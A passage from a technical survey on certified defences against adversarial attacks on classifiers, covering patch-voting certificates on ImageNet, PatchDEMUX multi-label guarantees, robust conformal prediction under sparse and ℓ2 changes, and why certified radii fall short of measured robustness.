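For k = 1, Salman and colleagues' gap condition certifies 38.3% of ImageNet images against 32 by 32 patches, and CostCert certifies 41.0% with the same type of transformer and the same strip width. Clean votes probably account for only part of this small difference, because CostCert's transformer was also one percentage point more accurate without an attack. The shared budget matters much more for longer lists.

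### Results on ImageNet

Zhou and colleagues compared three methods that use the same vision transformer and 19-pixel strips. The separate test compares clean votes one rival at a time. PatchGuard does the same but discards a group of adjacent votes for each label. The table gives the results in per cent for 32 by 32 pixel patches, which cover 2% of the image.

| Labels returned (k) | Accuracy without attack, separate test and CostCert | Accuracy without attack, PatchGuard | Certified, separate test | Certified, PatchGuard | Certified, CostCert |
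|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3 | 68.9 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 41.0 |
| 2 | 80.2 | 78.4 | 47.2 | 52.5 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 84.2 | 82.0 | 49.8 | 57.1 | 59.4 |
| 4 | 86.3 | 84.0 | 51.2 | 60.0 | 63.6 |
| 5 | 87.7 | 85.1 | 52.1 | 62.2 | 66.4 |

The separate test and CostCert rank the labels by the same votes, so the difference between their certified accuracies comes entirely from their proofs. The difference is zero for k = 1, where an attacker needs to raise only one rival label, and grows to 9.6 percentage points for k = 3 and 14.3 for k = 5. This is the clearest evidence that bounding the rivals jointly matters in practice for top-k lists.

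PatchGuard is better than CostCert for a single label. Its advantage disappears at k = 2, and discarding votes lowers its accuracy on unattacked images by one to three points. Zhou and colleagues note that CostCert could also use PatchGuard's way of ranking labels, but they did not test the combination.

The next table shows certified accuracy for patches that cover 1% and 3% of the image, with sides of 23 and 39 pixels.

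| Labels returned (k) | 1%, PatchGuard | 1%, CostCert | 3%, PatchGuard | 3%, CostCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 46.1 | 40.0 | 37.0 |
| 2 | 57.2 | 57.2 | 48.7 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 61.6 | 63.2 | 53.3 | 56.5 |
| 4 | 64.5 | 66.9 | 56.2 | 60.8 |
| 5 | 66.5 | 69.6 | 58.3 | 64.0 |

CostCert's lead over PatchGuard grew with the size of the patch and the length of the list, k. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. For k = 5 and patches covering 2.4% of the image, CostCert certified 68.4% of CIFAR-100 images and 66.8% of traffic signs, compared with 63.9% and 58.4% for PatchGuard.

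The choice of base classifier also matters. Xiang and colleagues originally used small regions and a convolutional network, and certified 52.9% of ImageNet images for k = 5 and 2% patches. PatchGuard with strips and a transformer reaches 62.2%. CBN's published figure for the same task is 10%.

The guarantees still reduce accuracy. In Salman and colleagues' tests, an ordinary vision transformer was right on 81.8% of ImageNet images, about 11 points more than CostCert's smoothed version with one label. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) still describes this loss as a weakness of smoothing defences. Wider strips recover some of the lost accuracy. When Salman and colleagues widened the strips from 19 to 37 pixels, accuracy without an attack rose from 69.3% to 73.2%, and certified accuracy against 32 by 32 patches stayed at about 38%.

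### Larger patches

The separate test tends to fail abruptly as the patch grows. Once the true label has N clean votes or fewer, even a wrong label with none could catch up, so all 999 wrong labels become threats at once. The smallest k that the test can certify then jumps to 1,000, which is no guarantee. The median across ImageNet images was 1 at a patch side of 32 pixels and 1,000 at 48 pixels. PatchGuard's median reached 1,000 at 80 pixels.

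CostCert's guarantee weakens more gradually. For a photograph of a marmot, the smallest certified k was:

| Patch side | Separate test | PatchGuard | CostCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 48 pixels | 1,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 80 pixels | 1,000 | 1,000 | 11 |

When the patch was 96 pixels on a side and covered 18% of the image, PatchGuard certified no images in any of the three collections for k = 5 or k = 10. CostCert still certified between 29.9% and 57.3% of images, depending on the collection and k.

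At this size, the other methods fail even when the vote is unanimous. The transformer gave the right label on all 224 strips for 2,365 ImageNet images. A 96-pixel patch touches 114 strips and leaves 110 clean votes for the true label. In the separate test, every rival could receive 114 votes and overtake it. PatchGuard allows the true label to lose another group of up to 114 votes, so it could lose all 110. Under CostCert, two rivals would need 220 votes between them to draw level, but the patch can change only 114, so the true label stays in the top two.

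In general, a unanimous vote certifies the top k if

k × (224 − N) > N,

which is the same ceiling as for random ablation, with N/224 in place of Δ. With 19-pixel strips, the largest certifiable patch side is 93 pixels for k = 1, 131 for k = 2 and 168 for k = 5. The separate test never gets beyond 93, however long the list.

CostCert can use the same votes to certify any patch size, so the operator does not have to choose one before classifying an image. PatchGuard discards a group of votes whose size must be set in advance, and it gives no guarantee for patches too large for that group. A larger group covers larger patches but discards more genuine votes. At k = 5, PatchGuard's accuracy without an attack falls from 86.0% with a group sized for 1% patches to 84.4% with one sized for 3% patches, while CostCert's stays at 87.7%.

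## Multi-label guarantees against image patches

The vote-based patch defences above protect one true label in a list of fixed length. PatchDEMUX, by Jacob and colleagues, covers all the labels of a multi-label classifier and lets the number of returned labels vary. It treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question, such as whether the image contains a boat, and answers each one with an existing patch defence for single-label classifiers. Jacob, Xiang and Mittal first presented the idea as Multi-Label PatchCleanser.

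In principle, any certified single-label defence would work, but some require special networks, so an operator would need one such network per label. Jacob and colleagues chose PatchCleanser, which works with any classifier. An ordinary multi-label network gives every label a score, and a label counts as a "yes" if its score is above a threshold, so one run gives a yes-or-no result for every label.

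### Hiding the patch with masks

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) hides a small part of the image and keeps the rest, the reverse of ablation. It uses a set of blank squares, or *masks*, placed so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it is.

To build the set, a program slides a mask across the image in equal steps, with

mask side = patch side + step − 1.

If a patch begins before the next mask, it begins at most step − 1 pixels into the current mask and so ends inside it. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, six mask positions in each direction require steps of 33 pixels and masks 64 pixels wide. Each of the resulting 36 masks hides about 8% of the image, whereas a 19-pixel strip leaves only about 8% visible.

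PatchCleanser then classifies an image in up to two rounds:

1. Apply each mask on its own and classify the 36 masked images. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the most common one and add every second mask to it in turn. If all the answers for one of these first masks agree, return that answer.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the most common answer from the first round.

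The certificate requires the network to give the right answer on the unattacked image under every pair of masks, including the same mask twice. With 36 masks, a program has to check 666 different masked images.

To see why this is enough, let M be a mask that covers the patch. With M in place, the attacked and original images are identical, so the network is right whenever M is one of the masks. The first round cannot be unanimous for a wrong answer, because the network answers correctly under M. The second round cannot return a wrong answer either, because M is also among the second masks. If the most common answer from the first round is wrong, the answer under M differs from it and stays right when any second mask is added, so the second round returns the right answer. The procedure therefore reaches the last step only if the most common answer is right.

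With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser classifies 83.9% of unattacked ImageNet images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same network without a defence. It certifies 62.1% against 32 by 32 patches, whereas the strip-based defences certify 41% to 44% for a single label. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026) report 75.5% in *CertMask* with only one round of masking, but they did not test multi-label classifiers.

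PatchCleanser also certifies 20.5% of images against patches 112 pixels wide, beyond the 93-pixel limit for certifying a single label with 19-pixel strips. But the operator has to choose the patch size and shape in advance, and defending against stronger attackers takes more masks. If the attacker may use any rectangle that covers 1% of the image, Xiang and colleagues need masks of six shapes, and certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images falls from 68.2% to 49.8%. Certified accuracy is 45.8% against two square patches of 1% each and 63.2% against one patch of 2%.

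### Counting the certain answers

PatchDEMUX checks the certificate separately for each label, which limits three counts under any attack:

- *True positives*, the true labels that the classifier returns, number at least as many as the true labels with a certificate.
- *False negatives*, the true labels that it misses, number at most as many as the true labels without one.
- *False positives*, the false labels that it returns, number at most as many as the false labels without one.

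Write TP, FN and FP for these limits. The guaranteed scores are

certified precision = TP / (TP + FP) and certified recall = TP / (TP + FN).

Precision rises with the number of true positives and falls with the number of false positives, so taking the worst case for both gives a valid lower bound. For example, suppose two of an image's three true labels have a certificate and four false labels do not. Certified recall is then 2/3, and certified precision is 2/(2 + 4), or 1/3.

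TP is the guaranteed overlap q, so recall for one image means the same as in MultiGuard. Precision also depends on the false labels that an attack might add, and an average MS-COCO image has about 77 false labels.

### One patch in one place

Adding up these worst cases can overstate the damage a single patch can do. Jacob and colleagues give the example of an image with a dog, a bicycle and people. A patch in the bottom left corner could hide the dog and the bicycle from the classifier, and a patch near the top could hide the people. None of the three labels has a certificate, so certified recall is 0/3. But one patch cannot be in both places, so the classifier still detects at least one label and recall is at least 1/3.

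PatchDEMUX records which masks are safe for each label. A mask M is safe for a label if the network correctly predicts whether the label applies under M combined with every second mask. No patch covered by M can then change the final prediction for that label, even if predictions under other pairs of masks are wrong, because PatchCleanser's proof relies only on pairs that include the mask over the patch.

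For each mask, the program counts the true labels for which that mask is unsafe. The largest count is the new limit on false negatives, and the remaining true labels count as true positives. The same calculation for false labels limits the false positives. As with the joint bounds on votes, the improvement comes from a resource the attacker can use only once. Here, the attacker has only one patch position for all the labels.

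The main published figures still slightly understate the guaranteed robustness, because they combine the worst patch position for true labels with the worst patch position for false labels, and these may differ.

### Results on MS-COCO and PASCAL VOC

Jacob and colleagues tested PatchDEMUX on about 41,000 images from MS-COCO (80 classes) and about 5,000 from PASCAL VOC 2007 (20 classes). They used a vision transformer, 36 masks and a patch covering about 2% of the image. The table gives precision in per cent at three levels of recall. The VOC figures come from the paper's supplement.

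| Data | Setting | 25% recall | 50% recall | 75% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | No defence, no attack | 99.9 | 99.7 | 96.1 |
| | PatchDEMUX, no attack | 99.9 | 99.2 | 87.8 |
| | Certified, label by label | 95.4 | 51.0 | 22.7 |
| | Certified, using patch position | 95.7 | 56.0 | 26.4 |
| VOC 2007 | No defence, no attack | 99.8 | 99.7 | 98.5 |
| | PatchDEMUX, no attack | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
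| | Certified, label by label | 90.5 | 74.7 | 38.1 |
| | Certified, using patch position | 90.6 | 75.7 | 40.3 |

When there is no attack, the defence reduces performance only slightly, except at high recall on MS-COCO. The performance it guarantees under attack is much lower. An MS-COCO image has 2.9 true labels on average, so at 50% certified recall about 1.5 of them are certain to stay in the prediction, and a precision of 56.0% means that an attacker could add up to about 1.1 false ones. At 75% certified recall, about 2.2 true labels are certain to stay, but the attacker could add about six false ones.

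The threshold causes this trade-off. Lowering it makes true labels more likely to keep their "yes" under the masks, but also makes false labels more likely to get one. Figures in the same column generally come from different thresholds, so an operator who wants 50% certified recall should not expect 99.2% precision on unattacked images.

Counting by patch position adds five percentage points to certified precision at 50% recall on MS-COCO but only one on VOC. It can help only if at least two true labels or two false labels lack a certificate, which is probably less common with 20 classes than with 80. Combining two different worst positions seems to lower certified precision only slightly. At 50% recall on MS-COCO, the combined bound is 56.0%, compared with 58.2% if the attacker chooses the position that removes the most true labels and 62.1% if the attacker chooses the one that adds the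 most false labels.

Jacob and colleagues point out that small objects are a particular problem because a mask can hide them completely. With 36 masks, each mask has about four times the area of the patch, so it can hide some objects that the patch cannot. Jacob and colleagues raised the MS-COCO network's certified precision at 50% recall from 43.7% to 56.0% by training it on images with pairs of masks chosen to make its errors as large as possible. A ResNet trained the same way reached 44.4%.

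More masks also help, because each one can be smaller, but they take more time. These are the results on MS-COCO, with precision measured before the training on masked images:

| Masks | Share of the image each mask hides | Precision without attack at 50% recall | Certified precision at 50% recall | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 97.0% | 20.6% | 0.3 seconds |
| 16 | 13% | 98.8% | 41.5% | 1.9 seconds |
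| 36 | 8% | 99.1% | 43.7% | 5.7 seconds |

Without a defence, the network takes 0.03 seconds per image. Sixteen masks are a good compromise, since they take a third as long as 36 and lose about two points of certified precision. With 36 masks, answering all 80 questions takes only about four times as long as answering one (1.5 seconds), because each run of the network covers every label. The extra time comes from the second round, which at least one label is more likely to need when there are more labels.

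The guarantees weaken quickly for larger patches. Without the training on masked images, certified precision at 50% recall is 66.4% when the patch covers 0.5% of the image, 23.0% when it covers 8%, and 7.0% when it covers 32%.

### Images that already carry a patch

Jacob and colleagues compute certificates only for test images, because the check requires the true labels. An operator could use the network's own answers instead, but the check would then fail on the images that most need a certificate. In *MRCert*, Zhou and colleagues prove that, for single-label masking defences, if an image has a certificate and a patch changes the network's answer, the patched image cannot have a certificate. The mask that covers the patch restores the original answer, which contradicts the network's answer for the patched image without the mask. PatchCleanser still returns the right answer, but the operator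 has no proof that it is right. In PatchDEMUX, this problem would affect only the labels whose answers the patch changes.

Strip-based voting and MRCert, which applies up to four masks at once, can both certify patched images. For 15.6% of ImageNet images, MRCert guarantees that the original and every version with a 32 by 32 patch get the correct label and a certificate. The best strip-based method in the same comparison does so for 12.1%. MRCert is also more accurate without an attack (81.3% against 71.4%), but neither result covers images with several labels.

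### Separate questions and ranked lists

An invented photograph of a lighthouse and the sea illustrates how PatchDEMUX differs from a ranked list. The network answers all five questions correctly, but a patch could change some of the answers:

| Label | Right answer | Where a patch could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | yes | left |
| Sea | yes | bottom |
| Boat | no | top |
| Castle | no | top |
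| Pier | no | nowhere |

When each label is certified separately, only the answer for the pier is certain, so certified precision and recall are both zero. Counting by patch position shows that a patch can remove at most one true label and add at most two false ones, so recall is at least 1/2 and precision is at least 1/3. The precision bound is too low because no single patch causes both of these worst cases. A patch at the top adds two false labels but leaves both true ones in place. The lowest precision any single patch can cause is 1/2.

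Suppose a voting classifier returns three labels for the same photograph. The lighthouse has 45 votes, the sea 40, the boat 8, the castle 4 and the pier 3, and a patch can alter any 22 of them. To push the sea off the list, the attacker must reduce it to 18 votes and raise both the boat and the castle to 18. Raising them takes 10 + 14 = 24 votes, more than the 22 the patch can alter, so both true labels, the lighthouse and the sea, stay on the list. Certified recall is 1 and certified precision is 2/3.

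The example uses invented numbers, so it cannot show which design is more robust. Jacob and colleagues did not test a ranked list, and MultiGuard covers only ℓ2 changes, so there appear to be no measurements comparing the two designs against patches.

The designs differ in the errors they allow. In this example, the list of three always contains a false label, even without an attack, and on an image with five true labels it would miss at least two. PatchDEMUX returns exactly the two true labels without an attack and between one and four labels under attack. Its certificates for "no" answers limit how many false labels an attacker can add, while the ranked list limits false labels only through its fixed length.

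In the ranked list, the boat and the castle compete for the same 22 votes, which protects the sea. With a separate question for each label, a patch at the top can add the boat and the castle at once, and it could add the pier too if that label were also vulnerable there. But, as with MultiGuard, competition for votes can also push true labels out of the prediction when there is no attack.

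## Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage under sparse changes

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of labels that contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The set includes more labels for inputs that seem harder to classify. The method works with any trained classifier and requires only some labelled data kept out of training. Robust versions aim to preserve the chosen probability when an attacker changes the input.

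### Setting the threshold

The classifier gives every label a score, for example the probability that a neural network assigns to it. The procedure has three steps:

1. Record the score of the true label for each of n labelled inputs, the *calibration set*.
2. Choose a threshold that about 90% of these scores reach.
3. For a new input, return every label whose score reaches the threshold.

Suppose n = 99 and the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, its true label's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It falls below the threshold only if it is among the ten lowest, which happens 10% of the time. The *coverage*, the probability that the set contains the true label, is therefore 90%.

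This argument requires *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the 100 inputs is equally likely. It does not require an accurate classifier, since even random scores would give 90% coverage, but the prediction sets would be large. The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration inputs, the threshold's coverage varies from one calibration set to another with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

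### Restoring coverage under attack

An attacker can remove the true label from the set by pushing its score below the threshold. The altered inputs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration inputs, so the argument about ranks fails. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reports tests in which very small changes to CIFAR-10 images reduced the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction to nearly zero.

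Worst-case bounds on the scores restore the guarantee. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, describe two ways to use them:

- **When classifying a new input:** For each label, compute an upper bound on its score over all inputs within the attacker's reach of the received one. Return the label if this bound reaches the threshold. The unattacked original is one of these inputs, so the new set contains every label that the ordinary procedure would return for the original.
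- **When calibrating:** Replace each calibration score with a lower bound on its value after an attack, and set the threshold from these bounds. The same bound for a new input reaches this threshold 90% of the time, and an attack cannot push the true label's score below it.

Both ways make the sets larger. The second is faster because it needs bounds only for the true labels of the calibration inputs. With 204 calibration images and 100 test images from CIFAR-10, it reduced the total time from 3.08 to 0.94 seconds.

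### Bit-flipping noise for sparse data

The bounds are useful only if scores change slowly, so all the methods below use scores from randomized inputs. Gaussian noise does not suit binary data, and flipping every entry with the same probability destroys data that is mostly zeros. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) gives the example of Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,810 papers. Flipping each possible link with 1% probability would add about 28 random links per paper, compared with about six real ones.

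They therefore flip zeros with a much lower probability than ones. They also set separate limits on the attacker's additions (zeros turned into ones) and deletions (ones turned into zeros). To cover any r changed entries, a program certifies every way of dividing r between additions and deletions.

The bound comes from the same worst-case argument as the top-k certificate for ablation. The likelihood ratio depends only on how many of the attacker's changed entries the noise flips, so r changed entries give r + 1 possible ratios, however large the input is.

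The Cora-ML experiments below apply this noise to the papers' attributes, with flip probabilities of 60% for ones and 1% for zeros. Suppose a given label scores highly on 90% or 60% of the noisy versions. The smallest shares that could remain after an attack are:

| Attack | Starting from 90% | Starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 deletion | 83.5% | 34.0% |
| 3 deletions | 55.1% | 1.7% |
| 1 addition | 54.5% | 36.4% |
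| 1 addition and 3 deletions | 34.6% | 1.1% |

One deletion reduces the share of noisy versions in which the affected entry is 1 from 40% to 1%. In the worst case, the label scores highly on all versions with a 1 and on five sixths of those with a 0, which together make up the 90%. After the attack, the label scores highly on only 1% plus five sixths of 99%, or 83.5%, of the versions. Starting from 90%, one addition lowers this worst-case share about as much as three deletions, because the noise rarely adds a 1.

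### Using the whole distribution of scores

The 2024 method, CAS, averages each label's score over the noisy versions and bounds this average using both its value on the received input and the distribution of the scores. The 2021 method by Gendler and colleagues, which introduced robust conformal prediction, uses only the average's value on the received input.

Suppose a label's average score is 0.5 and the attack's ℓ2 size equals the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise. If nothing else is known, the average could rise to 0.84, because half the noisy versions might score 1 and the other half 0. But if every version scores 0.5, the average cannot rise. CAS divides the range of scores into intervals, bounds the share of versions above each boundary and combines the results. For binary data, it does the same with bit-flipping noise.

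On Cora-ML, Zargarbashi and colleagues used 10,000 noisy versions per input and 100 to 150 calibration papers. CAS returned smaller sets than a version of the earlier method adapted to binary data, and its advantage grew with the size of the attack. They plotted the set sizes but did not list them. They also did not account for sampling error in these results, so the coverage guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many samples. In CIFAR-10 results that did account for it, the earlier method returned almost all ten labels against large attacks, while CAS still returned small sets.

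CAS can also protect against changes to the calibration data. Without this protection, changing one calibration label in a CIFAR-10 test reduced coverage from 89.7% to 87.2%. CAS restored coverage to 90.0% by using the lowest threshold that any one changed label could produce, and the average set grew from 1.41 to 1.58 labels.

### One bound for all inputs

BinCP, the method of Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, checks whether each label's score reaches a cut-off τ on each noisy version of the input. The prediction set contains every label whose score reaches τ on a large enough share of the noisy versions. This is a vote in which each noisy version can count for any number of labels.

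To calibrate, the program fixes the required share p, for example 60%, and finds the highest τ at which enough of the true labels in the calibration set pass. It then calculates how far an attack could reduce a share of p and accepts every label with at least that lower share. For Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 and attacks of ℓ2 size 0.25, the required share falls from 60% to 40%. The same calculation applies to every input and label. Bounding the calibration inputs gives the same sets as bounding the new input, because the upper and lower bounds are inverses of each other.

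Yes-or-no counts also require fewer samples, because the exact binomial intervals used for label probabilities are usually narrower than intervals for averages of continuous scores. BinCP gives small sets on CIFAR-10 with about 150 noisy versions per image, while CAS's sets grow considerably when it uses fewer than 2,000.

On Cora-ML, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski set p to 90% because three deletions could reduce a share of 60% to 1.7% (see the table of worst-case shares), and almost any label would meet such a low requirement. They tested up to one addition and three deletions with 2,000 noisy versions, 90% coverage and full allowance for sampling error. BinCP returned smaller sets than CAS throughout. More samples helped CAS considerably but made almost no difference to BinCP. These results also appear only as curves.

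The Cora-ML results are useful mainly for comparing the methods. As Zargarbashi and Bojchevski point out, the model has access to the clean network during training, so it could become perfectly robust by memorising that network. If new papers arrive already altered, they can affect the scores of the calibration papers they are linked to, and the guarantee does not cover this case.

### One noisy version per input

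*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) presents RCP1, which runs the classifier on a single noisy version of each input. RCP1 is ordinary conformal prediction on noisy inputs with a higher coverage target.

For a given input and threshold, let β be the probability, over the noise, that the true label passes the threshold. An attack cannot reduce β below a known bound. This bound is a convex function of β, so its average over all inputs is at least its value at the average β. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees that the average β meets a chosen target, so a high enough target keeps coverage at 90% or more under the worst attack. With σ = 0.5, the target is 96.3% for attacks of ℓ2 size 0.25 and 98.9% for size 0.5.

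The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.5) and 90% guaranteed coverage. It gives the average number of labels per set, with the measured coverage in brackets. CAS and BinCP used 2,000 noisy versions per image.

| Attack size (ℓ2) | CAS | BinCP | RCP1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2.8 (95.7%) | 2.4 (94.3%) | 2.7 (92.1%) |
| 0.25 | 3.3 (97.4%) | 2.8 (96.2%) | 3.7 (96.6%) |
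| 0.50 | 4.2 (98.7%) | 3.5 (98.0%) | 5.3 (99.0%) |
| 0.75 | 5.7 (99.6%) | 4.3 (98.7%) | 10.0 (100%) |

As with MultiGuard, none of these guarantees covers an attack that rewrites even one pixel. The measured coverage is above 90% because the sets are large enough for the worst attack. Raising the guarantee to 95% at an attack size of 0.5 increases BinCP's average set size from 3.5 to 4.5 labels and CAS's from 4.2 to 6.4.

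At perturbation size 0.75, RCP1 needs a coverage target of 99.7%. A threshold for that target requires about 370 calibration images, but the experiment used about 205, so RCP1 had to return all ten labels. A larger calibration set would probably help.

RCP1's main advantage is speed. With one noisy version of each picture, it produces sets about as large as BinCP's with 64 to 128. Processing 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a large transformer takes 33 seconds with one version per picture and 71 minutes with 128. With a smaller network and an attack size of 0.06, RCP1's ImageNet sets contain 14 labels on average, and 43% of them have at most five.

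RCP1 gives a weaker guarantee than CAS and BinCP. With those two methods, if the ordinary procedure would include the true label for the original input, that label stays in the set after an attack, apart from sampling error. RCP1 guarantees coverage only on average over the noise, so an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break the guarantee. RCP1's sets also vary more between runs.

### Ablation as a source of bounds

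None of the three methods uses ablation, so the derivation below does not come from these papers. The closest published statement is Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's remark that their proof extends to bounds that add or subtract a constant.

The program averages each label's score, between 0 and 1, over all ablated versions of the input. An attack can alter at most a share Δ of these scores, each by at most 1, so the average moves by at most Δ, as a label probability does. The program lowers the ordinary threshold by Δ to keep the coverage guarantee.

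Suppose calibration gives a threshold of 0.30 and the attacker can change three pixels of a 1,024-pixel image with 50 visible pixels per version, so Δ = 0.14. The robust set then includes every label with an average score of at least 0.16. If the ten labels score 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.08 and six times 0.02, the set grows as follows:

| Changed pixels | Threshold | Labels returned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1 |
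| 1 | 0.251 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.205 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.160 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.118 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.040 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 10 |

If the program estimates the averages from a sample, it also has to allow for sampling error.

The ideas behind the three methods also apply here. With the CAS approach, if a label scores 0.18 on every ablated version, the attacker can raise 14% of these scores by at most 0.82 each. The average is then at most 0.295, below 0.30, so the program can leave the label out. In BinCP, the required share of yeses falls from p to p − Δ. In RCP1, the coverage target rises from 90% to 90% + Δ, so the method fails once Δ reaches 10%, and in this example it can cover at most two changed pixels.

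### Coverage compared with a top-k certificate

A top-k certificate applies to a single input. For example, it can guarantee that the first label for a particular image stays in the top three when up to four pixels change. Coverage, however, is an average over inputs, so it can be much lower for some inputs than for others. If 80% of inputs are easy and have 98% coverage, the other 20% can have only 58% coverage and the average is still 90%. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input without strong assumptions about the data.

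A top-k certificate can guarantee that a label stays on the list but not that the label is correct. Conformal prediction gives a probability that the true label is in the set, even though the operator does not know which label is true. This probability assumes that the new inputs, before any attack, resemble the calibration data, which a top-k certificate does not need to assume.

The top-k list also has a fixed length, while a conformal set can grow until it contains every label, at which point it meets the coverage guarantee but is useless. An attacker may aim for large sets, and the coverage guarantee does not prevent this. Average set size can hide such failures. If half the sets contain one label and the other half contain all 1,000, the average is about 500, although half the sets are precise and the other half are useless.

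These sets assume that each input has one true label. When an input has several, *conformal risk control* limits the average share of correct answers that the output misses. This is similar to a guaranteed overlap, but it holds only on average. Zargarbashi and colleagues extended RCP1 to this task and tested it on street scenes. The program marks the pixels that may belong to a car and may miss at most 15% of the true car pixels on average. Protecting this limit against attacks of ℓ2 size 0.06 increased the marked area from 8.3% to 11.0% of the image, while the measured share of missed car pixels fell from 14.0% to 8.3%.

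## How far the guarantees fall short of actual robustness

Levine and Feizi's certificate for handwritten digits covers a median of 8 changed pixels, but their attack on the same classifier had to change a median of 31. They used the Pointwise attack by Schott and colleagues, which starts from a heavily altered image that the classifier gets wrong and restores pixels one at a time as long as the answer stays wrong. It needs only the classifier's outputs, which helps because counting votes gives an attacker no gradient to follow. Levine and Feizi attacked 275 digits, ran ten random starts on each and kept the smallest successful change. They collected 10,000 votes for every altered image the attack tried and counted it as a success when the classifier gave no answer.

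The certificate proves that no change to 8 pixels works on a typical digit, and the attack shows that some change to 31 pixels does. The true median radius is therefore between 8 and 30, if the 275 digits are representative. The upper limit could be too high, because the Pointwise attack stops when it cannot restore any more pixels, and a smaller set might also have worked. But causing a wrong answer instead of a refusal might take slightly more than 31 pixels.

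In Schott and colleagues' tests, the same attack had to change a median of 9 pixels to fool an ordinary network and 22 to fool their best defence. The evidence that voting makes a classifier more robust therefore comes from the attack, not from the certified 8 pixels alone, which is below the ordinary network's median.

### Sources of the gap

Sampling error accounts for very little of the gap. With 10,000 votes, the lower bound on a 90% vote share is about half a percentage point below the true share, while certifying a ninth pixel requires a vote share 3.6 points higher than certifying the eighth.

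Most of the gap comes from the assumption that the right label loses every vote from an ablated image that shows a changed pixel. With 45 visible pixels, even a unanimous vote certifies robustness to only 11 changed pixels, so a perfect base classifier and unlimited samples would raise the median only from 8 to 11. When 31 pixels change, 85% of the ablated images show at least one of them, and the assumption leaves the right digit with at most 15% of the votes. If the right digit is instead tied with a single rival at half the votes each, at least two fifths of the ablated images that show a changed pixel must still produce the right answer.

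Our own hypothetical calculation shows how much this assumption weakens the guarantee. Suppose the base classifier's answer never changed when only one of the 45 visible pixels did. An attacker would then need at least two changed pixels in the same ablated image to change the answer. If eight pixels change, 38% of the ablated images show at least one of them, but only 7% show two or more. The vote share required to certify against eight changed pixels would fall from 87.8% to 57.2%, and the largest certifiable radius would rise from 11 pixels to 28.

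The certificate also assumes that the base classifier's existing mistakes fall where they help the attacker most. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of the ablated images, the worst case is that none of these images show a changed pixel, so every vote the attacker can change is correct. If the mistakes were spread evenly, the vote share needed at eight pixels would be 80.4% instead of 87.8%. The maximum would still be 11 pixels, because a unanimous vote contains no mistakes.

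Jia and colleagues could prove their certificate almost tight because some base classifier with the same label probabilities does behave as badly as the certificate assumes. Raising the certificate by more than one pixel requires more information about the base classifier.

### Using knowledge of the base classifier

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo et al., 2022) defines a *perfect certificate* as the lowest probability that the right label can actually reach under attack, given full knowledge of the classifier. An ordinary certificate uses the lowest probability over all classifiers with the same votes. The paper compares the two for ℓ2 attacks and noise spread evenly over a ball. For an invented classifier with a narrow, cone-shaped region of wrong answers, the ordinary certificate can fall to almost zero in high dimensions even though the attack barely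 lowers the right label's probability. This happens because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume is near its surface, so a shifted ball barely overlaps the original, and the certificate counts everything outside the overlap as wrong answers.

Real networks also show signs of this problem. If the ordinary certificate is optimal for an image, the right label's probability must fall as the noise radius grows, but it rose for nearly half of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images.

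One remedy is to test the base classifier with several additional kinds of noise. The extra tests affect only the certificate, so accuracy stays the same. With enough kinds of noise, the certificate can get as close to perfect as desired, but the number required grows exponentially with the dimension unless something else is known about the classifier.

This remedy would help less with ablation. Ablated versions of the original image contain only original pixel values, however many pixels are visible, so they can't show how the base classifier reacts to a changed value. Learning that requires knowledge of the model itself. The ablated images can still show where the classifier already makes mistakes, which is how clean votes improve the patch certificates.

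*Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (2023) uses knowledge of the model's design for graph neural networks, which classify each node of a network using messages passed along its links. A changed node can affect a prediction only if its messages reach the node being classified, so the certificate accounts for the paths they can take. This certificate is provably tighter than the one from ordinary ablation and improves as the graph gets sparser. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) considers only base classifiers known to give the same answer for certain transformed versions of an input, and derives the best certificate under that restriction. Both results are still proofs because the model's design guarantees the property they use.

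### Text classifiers that hide random words

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applies ablation to text. Its method, RanMASK, replaces random words with the mask symbol that language models such as BERT learn to fill in during training. It tries to reduce the loss of votes by estimating how often the base classifier is right on the masked versions an attack affects.

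Let p be the right label's probability and D the set of changed positions. Zeng and colleagues prove that an attack lowers p by at most βΔ, where β is the probability that the base classifier is right on the original text, given that at least one position in D is visible. The right label therefore keeps its majority if

p − βΔ > ½.

This is correct for any given D, but the attacker chooses D, so a certificate must use the largest β over all possible D. RanMASK instead estimates the average β over random sets of positions. In tests with 200 random sets per text, this average was almost identical to p, so Zeng and colleagues use p in its place.

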